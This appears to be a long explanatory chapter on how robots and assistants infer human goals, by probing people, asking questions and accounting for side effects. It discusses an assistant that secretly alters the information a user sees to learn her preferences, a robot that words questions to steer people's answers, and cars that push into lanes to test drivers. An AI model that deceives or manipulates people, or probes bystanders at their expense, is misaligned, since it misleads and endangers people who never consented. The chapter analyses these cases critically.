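In a preliminary test, the assistant received a reward for the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. An assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 layouts. This share is far higher than in the main experiment, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

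Empowerment can also be a misleading measure for a bystander who reacts to the robot. Yang and colleagues define it as the mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow, or how much knowing the actions helps to predict the states. If each of the worker's moves takes her to one end of the workshop or the other, this equals how unpredictable her moves are. When she wants the axe and is alone, she goes to the axe end 80% of the time, which gives 0.72 bits. With the robot in her way, she goes there only 40% of the time, and her measured empowerment rises to 0.97 bits because the robot is keeping her from the tool she wants.

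An older definition uses the most empowerment she could have if she chose her moves freely. That is 1 bit in both cases because she can still walk to either end, so this definition doesn't detect the problem either. Empowerment also ignores which options a person has. If the robot replaced the axe with a saw, she could have as many options as before and still be unable to do her job.

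## Acting in order to test what people want

When the worker stays at the hammer end, she may want the hammer, or she may be avoiding the robot standing by the axe. The robot could walk over to the hammer and see what she does next. This would be a probe, an action the robot chooses at least partly because the person's response will reveal her goal.

Drivers often test each other, for example by edging towards a gap to see whether the driver alongside will let them change lanes. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way for automated cars to plan such manoeuvres, and researchers still compare newer methods with it.

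### A car that edges into the next lane

Sadigh and colleagues' car tried to find out whether a nearby driver was attentive or distracted. The method works the same way for a goal, or for any other fixed property of a person that the car can't see. To model the two kinds of driver, the researchers estimated a general driver's preferences from how people drove in a simulator, then weakened the preference for avoiding collisions in the distracted driver's model. The car used these models to predict how each kind of driver would respond to a manoeuvre, and it favoured manoeuvres that would draw different responses from the two.

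This produced three probes. On a highway, the car edged into the driver's lane or braked in front of her, and at an intersection it inched forward. An attentive driver would change speed to keep clear, but a distracted one would carry on.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to watch the road in some drives and play a phone game in others. One version of the car probed them, while the other only avoided collisions and learned from what it happened to observe. Across both versions, the car gave "attentive" an average probability of 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when she was distracted. The probing car's estimates were more accurate for both kinds of driver in all three scenarios. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but eight young volunteers are a narrow sample of drivers.

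A probe like this is riskiest for the distracted drivers it is meant to detect, because the sign of distraction is that they don't react to a car entering their lane. When a driver seemed distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less or backed out of the intersection. The tests were run in a simulator, so nobody could get hurt. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people accept being probed, and that safe exploration will be crucial.

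### One step of planning

Ideally, a robot would work out how learning something now would improve everything it does later. The table-carrying robot of Nikolaidis and colleagues did this, but its problem was very small. For a car with continuous steering and braking, the full calculation is intractable. Sadigh and colleagues therefore reward the car directly for becoming less uncertain. It chooses the action $x$ with the highest value of

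$$\underbrace{H(b) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(b')\bigr]}_{\text{expected information}} + \lambda\, r(x)$$

Here $b$ is the car's current belief, $b'$ is its belief after it has seen the response, $r(x)$ is the reward for its ordinary task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the task counts. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty:

$$H(b) = -\sum_g b(g)\log_2 b(g)$$

It is 0 when the car is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely.

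In the workshop, suppose the axe is on the wall and the robot will borrow it in a few minutes. After the robot has watched for a long time from the axe end, two explanations remain. Either the worker wants the axe and strongly avoids the robot (probability 1/7), or she wants the hammer and ignores the robot. The robot has time to watch one more move and can do so from either end.

| Where the robot stands | Chance that she goes to the axe end | Belief in the axe if she does | Belief in the axe if she doesn't | Expected information |
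|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axe end | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 bits |
| Hammer end | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.23 bits |

As before, the two kinds of worker behave alike while the robot is at the axe end. When the robot is at the hammer end, the axe-seeker goes to the axe end 95% of the time and the hammer-seeker 20%. The robot now starts with 0.59 bits of uncertainty. This would rise to 0.99 if the worker went to the axe end and fall to 0.08 if she didn't, so the expected uncertainty after the probe is 0.36 bits. A good probe can therefore leave the robot less certain than before, as it should if the robot was too sure.

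If walking over to the hammer reduces the robot's task reward by 0.2, the probe scores $0.23 - 0.2\lambda$, compared with 0 for staying. The robot goes if $\lambda$ is below about 1.15. It then watches what she does, updates its belief and repeats the calculation. Sadigh and colleagues' car plans a short sequence of actions this way and replans at every time step.

They chose $\lambda$ by experiment, because there is no natural way to convert bits into reward. The formula also accounts for the other person's interests only to the extent that the designer has included them in $r$. A car rewarded only for avoiding collisions and making progress on its own journey would brake in front of someone to gain a fraction of a bit of information.

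### Critical decision points

Some situations reveal more about people's goals than others. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* describes a planner that looks for critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. For each goal, the planner has a bank of policies, which are ways in which someone might pursue it. Averaging over the bank gives $\bar\pi_g(\cdot \mid s,h)$, the probabilities of the next action in state $s$ after history $h$. The planner measures how much the goals disagree by

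$$M(s,h) = \sum_{i<j} D\bigl(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot\mid s,h),\ \bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot\mid s,h)\bigr)$$

where $D$ is any symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A state is a critical decision point if $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

With two goals and two ends of the workshop, $D$ can be the difference between her probabilities of going to the axe end under each goal. With the robot away, this is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If the robot's presence at the axe end halves both probabilities, it is $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$, and if the robot has taken the axe, it is 0. The robot can therefore create a decision point by getting out of the way, without leading her anywhere.

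The planner looks several moves ahead, alternating between its own possible actions and the person's likely responses. It scores each possible sequence by how much it would advance the task and how much it would reveal about the person's goals. It then takes the first action in the best sequence, observes the person's response, and plans again.

In the main test, a robot and a simulated person took turns doing the steps to cook one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which meal it was. The robot favoured steps that many recipes share, such as fetching a spoon. Since neither side could repeat a step, this used up the uninformative steps and left the revealing ones to the person. For example, once all the ingredients for a salad or a stew were on the table, the person had to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

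A recipe took 18.7 steps on average when nobody wasted any. The table shows how many extra steps each method needed.

| Method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Decision points, taking account of earlier actions | 0.70 |
| Information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Decision points, ignoring earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian inference without steering the person | 11.0 |

An action can be a good way to learn what someone wants without being useful to her. The information-gain robot tended to commit too early, and in one trial it fetched an onion for a smoothie. With the best method, the robot usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through the recipe.

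The simulated cooks never made mistakes, changed their minds or waited to see what the robot would do. In the two trials with a real robot, one of the researchers played the cook. Cooking is also a joint task, so the robot usually takes over steps that the person wants done. A bystander may have wanted to do the steps herself, or may not have wanted them done at all.

### Driving people into the open

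The same researchers tested the method in a game of hide-and-seek, which is closer to the bystander's case because the hider reacts to the robot and doesn't cooperate with it. The hider follows one of several secret routes but dodges whenever it sees the seeker. A seeker that simply chased the hider kept triggering dodges, and its estimate of the route became inaccurate because it was seeing the hider's reactions instead of the hider's goal.

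The better seeker first showed itself to drive the hider towards a decision point, then got out of sight and watched which way the hider went. The researchers had computed the decision points assuming that the hider couldn't see the seeker, which was true while the seeker watched from hiding. This seeker was the fastest in all four simulated environments. In tests with real robots, where a researcher steered the hider, it took 27 steps on average to catch the hider, compared with 51 for the chasing seeker and 66 for one that searched at random. These times measure the inference only indirectly, because being in a good position may also help a seeker catch the hider sooner.

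Waiting for the reaction to end before drawing conclusions is sound, and a robot could do it without frightening anyone. But following the hide-and-seek strategy literally in the workshop would mean startling the worker into the middle of the room and then watching her from hiding.

### People who change their minds

Probing takes time, and a person's goal may change while the robot is still working it out. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) studies cooks who switch recipes partway through. The robot keeps several subsets of a cook's past actions, each of which might still be relevant to her current goal. When no subset fits any recipe, the robot infers that she has switched. It then looks for earlier actions that, together with her latest action, fit a new goal, and it keeps the more widely useful actions longest. For example, a cook who fetches yogurt for a smoothie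 may still want it if she switches to a parfait.

The robot then counts how many of the remaining recipes each possible action would serve. It does the actions that serve many recipes itself, which again leaves the person with the actions that serve only a few. Ghose and colleagues call these differentiating actions.

A simulation of all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes compared the active robot with a passive one that allows for changing goals but only watches. When the person kept to one goal, both robots made their last wrong guess about halfway through. When she switched, the active robot recognised the new goal sooner, even if she made mistakes on 10% of her steps. In a single trial with a real robot and a researcher as the cook, the active robot quickly detected a switch from a smoothie to a parfait when she put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The passive robot struggled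 to recognise the switch until the last step.

The test for a switch works because recipes are strict about which moves they allow. In the workshop, where any sequence of moves is possible with either goal, the test would never detect a switch. The robot could also mistake the cook's reaction to it for a switch. If the cook used the glass because the robot's arm was in front of the blender, the robot would start helping with a parfait that nobody wanted.

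### When a probe corrects the bias

Probing can remove the bias caused by the robot's presence, but only if the robot varies the right thing and correctly predicts how each kind of person will respond.

A naive robot would never move to test what the person wants. Its model assumes that she behaves the same wherever it stands, so it expects to learn the same amount from every position and has no reason to walk even a short distance. The information term helps a robot whose model allows that it may be affecting her, but it can't help a robot discover that its model has left something out.

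The robot should probe only to reduce its uncertainty about the worker's goal. If it tries to learn how strongly she reacts to its presence for its own sake, it may keep probing her after it already knows her goal.

A harder problem arises when people respond mainly to the probe. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) simulated a car that estimates whether another driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. Its objective rewards both reducing that uncertainty and steering the encounter towards a desired outcome. At an intersection where neither vehicle has right of way, the car makes small forward movements. The other driver takes them as a sign that the car is committed to going first, and yields.

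That avoids a deadlock, but the driver's yielding is poor evidence of what she wanted. Suppose that 95% of drivers who are happy to wait yield to a car that inches forward, and so do 90% of those in a hurry, because neither group wants a collision. If the car starts from even odds and sees the driver yield, it should put the probability that she was happy to wait at 0.51. If it wrongly assumes that only 30% of hurried drivers yield, it will put that probability at 0.76. It will then push in front of similar drivers more readily, and most of them will yield too. This is another self-confirming belief, and more probes of the same kind would only strengthen it.

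People may also learn what the probes are for. Sadigh and colleagues mention that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the robot probes her. Their car gives up when a driver seems distracted, so a driver who has noticed this can keep it out of her lane by pretending not to see it. Suppose attentive drivers at first hold course after 10% of nudges and distracted drivers after 80%. When a driver holds course, the odds that she is distracted then rise eightfold. If attentive drivers learn to hold course as often as distracted ones, a driver's response no longer indicates whether she is distracted, but a car with the old model still raises the odds eightfold each time she holds course.

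People also probe machines, as some pedestrians did with Soni and Fox's vehicle. When both sides probe, each may mistake the other's test for a real preference. A robot could reduce this problem by probing rarely and using actions that have some other purpose, but it would still have to check occasionally that people respond as its model predicts.

### Who pays for a probe

Braking to test how the driver behind responds delays her and exposes her to some risk, and a robot that picks up the hammer to see whether anyone objects keeps others from using it while it waits. A probe can also send people somewhere they would not otherwise have gone. That was the intended effect for the hide-and-seek seeker and the cooking robot, but it disrupts the plans of a bystander.

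An airport passenger also gets less out of the probe than a user does. The worker who shares a room with the robot all morning may benefit for hours from what it learns, but the passenger bears the full delay and is gone within seconds, when the information is no longer useful to her.

Chakravarty and colleagues limit one of these drawbacks, the risk of a bad outcome, with a measure called conditional value-at-risk. The car simulates possible futures, scores how bad each one is, and averages the scores of the worst ones (the worst 5 of 100 in the settings that performed best). It may take an action only if this average stays below a limit. The team ran 500 simulations of each scenario and compared their method with three earlier ones, two of which also probe.

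| Result | New method | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Safe merges | 96% | 82–92% |
| Average time to merge | 2.0 s | 4.7–6.8 s |
| Average gap to other vehicles when merging | 7.6 m | 8.1–9.8 m |
| Safe intersection crossings | 94% | 78–88% |
| Average time to cross | 4.1 s | 5.8–8.0 s |
| Average gap at the intersection | 5.7 m | 6.1–6.8 m |

The car was faster partly because it left other vehicles less room. Chakravarty and colleagues call this deliberate and safe, since the risk stays within the limit. But the designers set the limit, and the other driver, who shares the risk, has no say in it. She may also dislike a close pass even if it would almost never end in a crash. The method worked worst in dense, fast traffic, where the probes sometimes failed to reveal an aggressive driver and the car crashed or did not complete its manoeuvre. Real drivers may also react less predictably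 to probes than the simulated drivers did.

### Changing what people see

A robot can also probe people by changing the information they act on. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask when an assistant with exactly the same aims as a person would have a reason to do this. They say that an action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person more information.

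In their example, a woman chooses between two machines on a computer cluster. She has a strong preference about whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a weak preference between two brands of ordinary processor. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose a type of machine for her. If both machines have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. The assistant can learn more by altering the list so that one machine appears to have graphics processors.

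Altering the list can leave her better off on average, even though it deceives her about the machines. Suppose the wrong type is a loss of 10 to her and the wrong brand a loss of 1. If the assistant leaves the list alone, it has to guess the type later, with an expected loss of 5. If it alters the list, she chooses by type and ends up with the wrong brand half the time, for an expected loss of 0.5.

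She could make this unnecessary by using a code, such as choosing the first machine to mean that she prefers graphics processors. Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible, because she would have to ignore which machine she likes, and the two would have to agree on the code beforehand. They prove that in some games every optimal solution needs either interference or a person who gives up immediate reward to send a message.

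Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant and the person can send each other messages, there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant doesn't interfere and the person can take what she sees at face value. The proof assumes that messages take no time or effort and that both sides understand them. In practice, messages take time and people misread them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant even when an assistant can send text. An assistant with many decisions also can't reasonably ask about each one.

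They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for the interference. She ends up less certain about the world but not systematically wrong. A bystander doesn't know the policy. If the robot put the axe's label on a box of hammers to see which box she went to, she would believe the label and might walk across the workshop for a tool that wasn't there. She also never agreed to share the robot's aims, so an average benefit to both of them is a weaker justification for misleading her.

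### Charging the robot for the probe

A considerate agent should value information by how much it improves the agent's decisions, and subtract what the probe costs everyone involved. Let $V(x)$ be the expected improvement in the outcome of later decisions, for the robot and the person together, thanks to what probe $x$ reveals. Let $c_R(x)$ be the cost to the robot and $c(g,x)$ the cost to a person with goal $g$, compared with what would have happened if the robot had carried on without probing. If the robot weighs her welfare equally with its own, it should choose the probe with the highest value of

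$$V(x) - c_R(x) - \sum_g P(g)\,c(g,x)$$

and not probe at all if no probe has a positive value.

With the same losses as before (1.5 for hanging up the axe, 10 if the worker needs it and can't get it), a robot that sees a 1/7 chance that she needs the axe would keep it, with an expected loss of 1.43. If the robot first watches one move from the hammer end, there is a 31% chance that she goes to the axe end, in which case the robot hangs up the axe at a loss of 1.5. Otherwise it keeps the axe, with an expected loss of 0.10. The average is 0.53, so the probe reduces the expected loss by 0.90.

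Learning her goal for certain is worth 1.21, and two harsher probes would reveal it. The robot could carry the hammer to the far wall and see whether she goes after it, which would leave a hammer-seeker worse off by 2. Or it could hide the axe and see whether she looks for it, which would leave an axe-seeker worse off by 5. Suppose that each of the three probes leaves the robot worse off by 0.2, and that squeezing past the robot at the hammer end leaves a hammer-seeker worse off by 0.1.

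| Probe | Expected information | Value for the decision | Expected cost to the worker | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch from the hammer end | 0.23 bits | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Carry the hammer away | 0.59 bits | 1.21 | 1.71 | −0.70 |
| Hide the axe | 0.59 bits | 1.21 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

A robot that counted only information and its own effort would choose one of the harsher probes. With the charge included, it watches from the hammer end. Judging a probe by its effect on the robot's decision, rather than by the bits it yields, also prevents pointless probes. If the robot's belief were 0.5 and no likely response could bring it below 0.15, the robot would hang up the axe anyway, so it would gain nothing by testing her.

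Hiding the axe still has a positive value, and a robot that couldn't reach the hammer end would do it. Hiding the axe looks acceptable only because the robot thinks she probably doesn't want it, which is the belief the robot is supposed to be testing. A limit on $c(g,x)$ for every goal the robot hasn't ruled out, however unlikely, would fix this. With a limit of 1, the robot could not use either of the harsher probes.

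The rule doesn't help a robot that is already sure of the wrong answer. At a belief of 0.001, learning her goal would save at most 0.01, so the robot wouldn't cross the room to find out. Designers therefore shouldn't leave all testing to the robot's own calculation. When its work allows it to wait at either end, the robot can toss a coin to choose one. If an axe-seeker halves her visits to whichever end the robot is at, she goes to the axe end on 40% of her moves when the robot is there and on 90% when the robot is by the hammer, an average of 65%. As long as the axe is on the wall, even a naive robot gains an average of 0.42 in log-odds per move towards the right answer. This works however strongly people react to the robot, provided that they react equally at both ends and don't avoid its end completely.

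## Asking people what they want

The robot could also ask the worker whether she needs the axe. Her answer can explain her reaction as well as her goal. If she says she wants the axe but doesn't like squeezing past the robot, the robot can tell her apart from someone who wants the hammer and ignores the robot. It couldn't do this by watching from the axe end, however long it watched. But answering interrupts her work, so the robot must decide whether to ask based on a belief that its own presence may have distorted.

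### What an answer is worth

As before, the robot loses 1.5 by hanging up the axe, and a worker who wants the axe and can't get it loses 10. Let $p$ be the robot's belief that she wants it. Without asking, the robot takes the option with the smaller expected loss, which is $\min(1.5, 10p)$. If it knew her goal, it would hang up the axe only for an axe-seeker, at an expected loss of $1.5p$. A truthful answer is therefore worth

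$$W(p) = \min(1.5,\ 10p) - 1.5p$$

After the worker's first two moves to the hammer end, the robot with the correct reaction model had a belief of 4/13, or about 0.31, and the naive robot had a belief of 1/17, or about 0.06. The first would hang up the axe without asking, so an answer is worth

$$1.5 - 1.5 \times \tfrac{4}{13} \approx 1.04$$

The naive robot would keep the axe, so it values the same answer at

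$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{17} - 1.5 \times \tfrac{1}{17} = 0.50$$

If asking lowers the robot's and the worker's combined utility by 0.7, only the robot with the correct model asks. As with probes, the naive robot has less reason to ask as it becomes more certain. After the worker's fifth move to the hammer end, it values an answer at only 0.008.

The naive robot has more to gain from asking, because without an answer it makes the worse choice. Under the correct belief, keeping the axe has an expected loss of 3.08, and an answer would reduce this to 0.46. The answer is therefore worth 2.62, but the robot values it at 0.50.

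The bias can encourage questions early on, though it discourages them later. An answer is worth most at a belief of 0.15, where the robot is undecided between its two options. After one move to the hammer end, the naive robot's belief is 0.20 and the correct belief is 0.40. The naive robot therefore values an answer at 1.20, while a robot with the correct belief values it at 0.90. A designer who suspects that a robot distorts what it sees should have it ask early, before it has watched long enough to become sure.

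Asking late may not help even if she answers honestly. Suppose the naive robot asks whether she needs the axe and assumes that one answer in 50 is wrong, so that a "yes" multiplies the odds that she needs it by 49. After her five moves to the hammer end, those odds are 1 to 1,024, so a "yes" raises the robot's belief only to 0.05, and it keeps the axe. If the robot instead discarded what it had inferred from her movements and returned to even odds when she answered, its belief would be 0.98.

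### Questions about side effects

A robot can also ask what it may change, without asking what anyone wants. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure it may change. It leaves the uncertain ones alone until the user gives permission. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve opening a door or moving a box that may hold something fragile.

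The robot first works out which features it would ever want to change, whatever the user allowed. A box that is on none of the good routes drops out, so the robot never asks about it. It may then ask one question, covering at most $k$ of the remaining features. Write $u(q,c)$ for the value of its best permitted plan if it asks about the features in $q$ and the user is in fact happy for it to change those in $c$. The maximum regret of a question is

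$$\mathrm{MR}(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\,\bigl[u(q',c) - u(q,c)\bigr]$$

This is the most the robot could lose by asking $q$ instead of another question $q'$ of the same size. The robot asks the question for which this maximum loss is smallest.

For example, suppose moving the hammer would save the workshop robot six minutes, moving the axe would save it four, and it may ask about only one of them. If it asks about the hammer, the worst case is that she refuses but would have let it move the axe, a regret of four minutes. If it asks about the axe, the worst case is the reverse, a regret of six minutes, so it asks about the hammer.

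This calculation doesn't use probabilities, so the naive robot's belief of 0.06 can't stop it from asking. The axe is also safe if the robot never asks, because the robot may not move it without permission. However, the robot may change its own location freely. If it parks in front of the axe, it changes no other feature, so it doesn't ask.

The method assumes that the user knows which changes are acceptable and reports them truthfully, and that permission to change one feature gives no information about whether the others may be changed. The robot asks the user who set the task, and that user may allow it to move something a bystander needs.

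Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials in which a robot crossed a grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm found the question with the smallest maximum regret and handled larger questions far better than an exhaustive search. A simpler greedy rule often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets. The gap between the two methods was widest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. No people took part, so the trials don't show whether real users would give useful answers.

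Sometimes the robot can't do its job without changing something it may not be allowed to change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh address this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. They try to minimize the number of side effects the robot must ask about before it finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists. A robot that can ask repeatedly also needs a rule for when to stop. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes an earlier method for learning a person's reward function, which stops asking questions once the maximum regret has fallen to an acceptable level. For a considerate agent, that level should depend on how much trouble the next question would cause the person.

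### Open-ended conversation

Permission questions work only for side effects the robot has thought of. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the list of possible goals grow during a conversation. In their example, someone asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a cake, then says it should be a vanilla cake for 12, and mentions that it can't contain dairy only after a further question.

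After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new sets of goals that fit what the person has said and removes unlikely ones. In one version of the method, the model then compares the sets in pairs and judges which is more likely. A set gets two points for each win and two against it for each loss, so three wins and one loss give it an estimated success rate of 6/8, or 0.75. The assistant acts on sets with a high rate and a low variance, and may ask more questions about the rest.

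The variance shrinks as the language model makes more comparisons, even if the person has said nothing new, so it measures how consistent the model is rather than how much evidence the person has given. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or that its estimates converge on the truth.

They tested it on grocery shopping, household tasks in a simulator and programming. It matched users' intentions better than assistants that relied on the conversation without keeping a list of goals. But the conversations were synthetic, based on user profiles, and a language model scored the results, with human raters as a check. The method also assumes that people's replies reveal their goals and that they will keep talking, for up to 30 rounds in the experiments. A passenger who wants to get past a cleaning robot won't talk to it for that long, though a user who wants a cake may.

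### Proposals that people can judge

A robot can save the person some talking by proposing something and letting her accept or reject it. She may reject a good proposal because it is too much trouble to work out whether it is good. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability that she accepts as

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\bigl(\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\bigr)$$

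where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. $\Delta V$ is how much better the proposal would be for her than the present situation, and $d$ is how far it departs from that situation. The function $g$ turns this distance into difficulty, $\rho$ is how strongly difficulty puts her off, and $\kappa$ is how decisively she responds.

The worker can easily judge the robot's offer to hang the axe on a nearer hook. An offer to rearrange the whole tool wall is harder to judge, so she may say no even though the new arrangement would suit her. A robot that ignored this difficulty would conclude that she liked the wall as it was.

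Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposals that reveal most about $\rho$ are ones she will probably reject. In their example, where $\Delta V = d$, $g(d) = d^2$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, she is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at a distance of 2. Her response is most informative at a distance of about 3, where the formula gives only about a 17% chance that she accepts.

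In simulations where this difficulty was the main obstacle, a planner that allowed for it and looked two proposals ahead did better than planners that ignored it or looked only one proposal ahead. The simulated users responded exactly as a model of this kind predicts. The planner was also rewarded only for the final result, with no penalty for making people consider proposals they would reject. For a bystander, each of those proposals is an interruption that brings no benefit.

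### Why answers can be biased too

A worker's spoken answer is also behaviour that the robot's presence can affect. The probability that she gives a particular answer depends on her goal, who is asking, how they ask, and what she thinks will happen next. A robot that takes every answer at face value is again failing to model its own influence on her behaviour.

An obvious risk is that she may say no out of politeness, because the robot is holding the axe when it asks whether she needs it and she doesn't want to be a nuisance. Suppose that 30% of axe-seekers do this and that hammer-seekers always say no. If the robot starts with the correct belief of 0.31 that she wants the axe, its belief after a "no" is still 0.12. It keeps the axe, and some polite axe-seekers go without. The value of asking falls from 1.04 to 0.25, even if the robot knows exactly how common such politeness is. If 40% of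 axe-seekers say no, asking is worth nothing, because a robot that allows for this should hang up the axe whatever she says.

Exaggeration does less damage. A hammer-seeker may say yes in case she needs the axe later, since the robot will hang it up for her. If 30% of hammer-seekers do this and axe-seekers always tell the truth, asking is still worth 0.73. The robot sometimes hangs up an axe that isn't wanted, but everyone who needs an axe gets one. The question should therefore make it easy to say yes. "I'm about to hang up the axe, unless you don't need it" is safer than "You don't need the axe, do you?"

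She may also not know the answer. Ma and colleagues base their method on cognitive science research which holds that people partly construct their preferences while being asked about them. If the worker hasn't chosen her next job and the robot asks whether she will be using the hammer, she may decide on the spot that she will. Her answer is then true partly because the robot asked. A robot that plans to keep the axe could gain by wording its questions this way, which makes its learning process riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.

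The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. An axe-seeker who avoids the robot is the person whose movements it misreads most, and she is also the hardest to ask because she stays at the other end of the room. If the robot questions only people who come near it, it will mostly hear from people who don't mind it.

### How questions change behaviour

Asking people about something they might do can change whether they do it. Psychologists call this the question–behaviour effect. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who later reported exercising from 14% to 26%. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites another study in which questions about drinking cut people's alcohol consumption by 18% a year later.

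The average effect is much smaller. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomised trials with more than 100,000 participants. Both reviews express the effect in standard deviations.

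| Evidence | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 116 published tests on many kinds of behaviour | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| The same tests, adjusted for 18 that seem to be missing | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 |
| 43 randomised trials on health | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| The six of these with preregistered plans | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

Both reviews found signs of publication bias, meaning that researchers are more likely to publish a study if it finds an effect. In a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) explain that this field is especially prone to it because researchers often test the effect as a small part of a larger study and don't report it when they find nothing. They also object that the earlier review included non-randomised studies and didn't formally assess their quality.

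Preregistration helps because researchers commit to a plan before they see the results. The six preregistered trials in the newer review included more than half of its participants and showed no effect on average. But those trials differed widely in their questions and measures, and the 22 trials with the lowest risk of bias did show an effect, of 0.07. Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent.

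Effects of 0.06 and 0.24 correspond, by a standard conversion, to odds ratios of about 1.1 and 1.5. Those ratios would raise the share of an axe-seeker's moves that go to the axe end of the workshop from 80% to 82% or 86%. The robot's presence at the axe end changed the same odds by a factor of six, so asking her a question would probably distort her later behaviour much less than having the robot in her way.

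The studies mostly covered behaviour such as health checks and blood donation, not tool use, so they are only a rough guide here. Wood and colleagues found larger effects in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17), and for behaviour that was easy and socially approved. Fetching an axe is easy but earns little social approval. The effect also faded with time. Asking in person had the same effect as using a questionnaire, but no study in either review tested a robot that stayed to watch after asking.

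Even a small effect of the question on her behavior makes her answer harder to check. Suppose she says she will use the axe and then does. The robot may take this as proof that her answer was accurate, but the question may have prompted her to fetch the axe, so her later movements are not fully independent evidence.

### What people learn from a question

A question also gives the worker information. If the robot asks whether she needs the axe, she learns that the robot might take it, and she may fetch it early or keep it beside her. If she says yes, she may expect to find it on the wall and stop checking. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title as the term for changes in what people know or believe that an agent causes but its objective doesn't call for.

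Some of these changes are false beliefs, which can come from what the agent says, from actions that people misinterpret, or from changes it makes without their knowledge. An agent can also leave people ignorant, for example by moving things to places they don't know about. Even a true belief can do harm. In one of the paper's examples, Bob's assistant tells him that the mall is open, so he goes there and catches an infection he would have avoided if he had thought it was closed.

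Klassen and colleagues extend the reward formula of *Be Considerate* to cover some of these cases. They replace $V(s)$, the value of the final state to the next person, with $V(h,s)$, where $h$ is everything that person has observed. The person chooses actions based on $h$, which may not include what is inside a closed cupboard, but the results of those actions depend on $s$.

They tried this in a simulated kitchen where a robot cooks a meal and leaves before a person comes in. The table shows how much worse off the robot made the person.

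| Situation | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes she can see everything | Robot allows for what she knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs the dishes and will check both cupboards | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She needs the utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | She never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| The robot can knock over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
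| An open cupboard shows her food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The second robot did care about the person, and put everything in the cupboard nearest to where she would come in. This would have saved her time if she had known to look there. The third robot put things back where she expected them, and took a penalty of 4 for doing so. But the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, and she never saw the robot at work, so the experiment doesn't cover conversation.

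In principle the formula could cover questions, because a question would be one more observation in $h$. The robot would then count it as a harm if its question led her to rely on an axe that the robot later took away. It wouldn't count a false belief that did her no harm, since the formula contains no direct penalty for false beliefs. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that real settings involve many people, whose aims may conflict.

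Asking can also lead people to reveal private information. If the robot asks the worker about her job in front of a colleague, the colleague hears the answer too. A delivery robot that asks someone whether she needs the ramp may prompt her to explain a disability to a stranger's machine. The robot could avoid this by leaving the ramp clear for everyone.

### People who did not agree to be asked

Even people who have chosen to have an assistant can tire of its questions. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that people lose trust in assistants that interrupt at bad times, and start ignoring them or turning off the features responsible. The researchers' own assistant learned general patterns from 1,000 simulated people, then adapted to each user. In a study with 34 participants, satisfaction, trust and comfort rose over several sessions as it adapted.

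A bystander can't turn off the robot's questions, and she may be gone before the robot learns when she minds them. She may feel that she has to reply, particularly if the robot waits in her way until she does. Some people can't reply because they are small children, don't speak the language or are wearing ear defenders.

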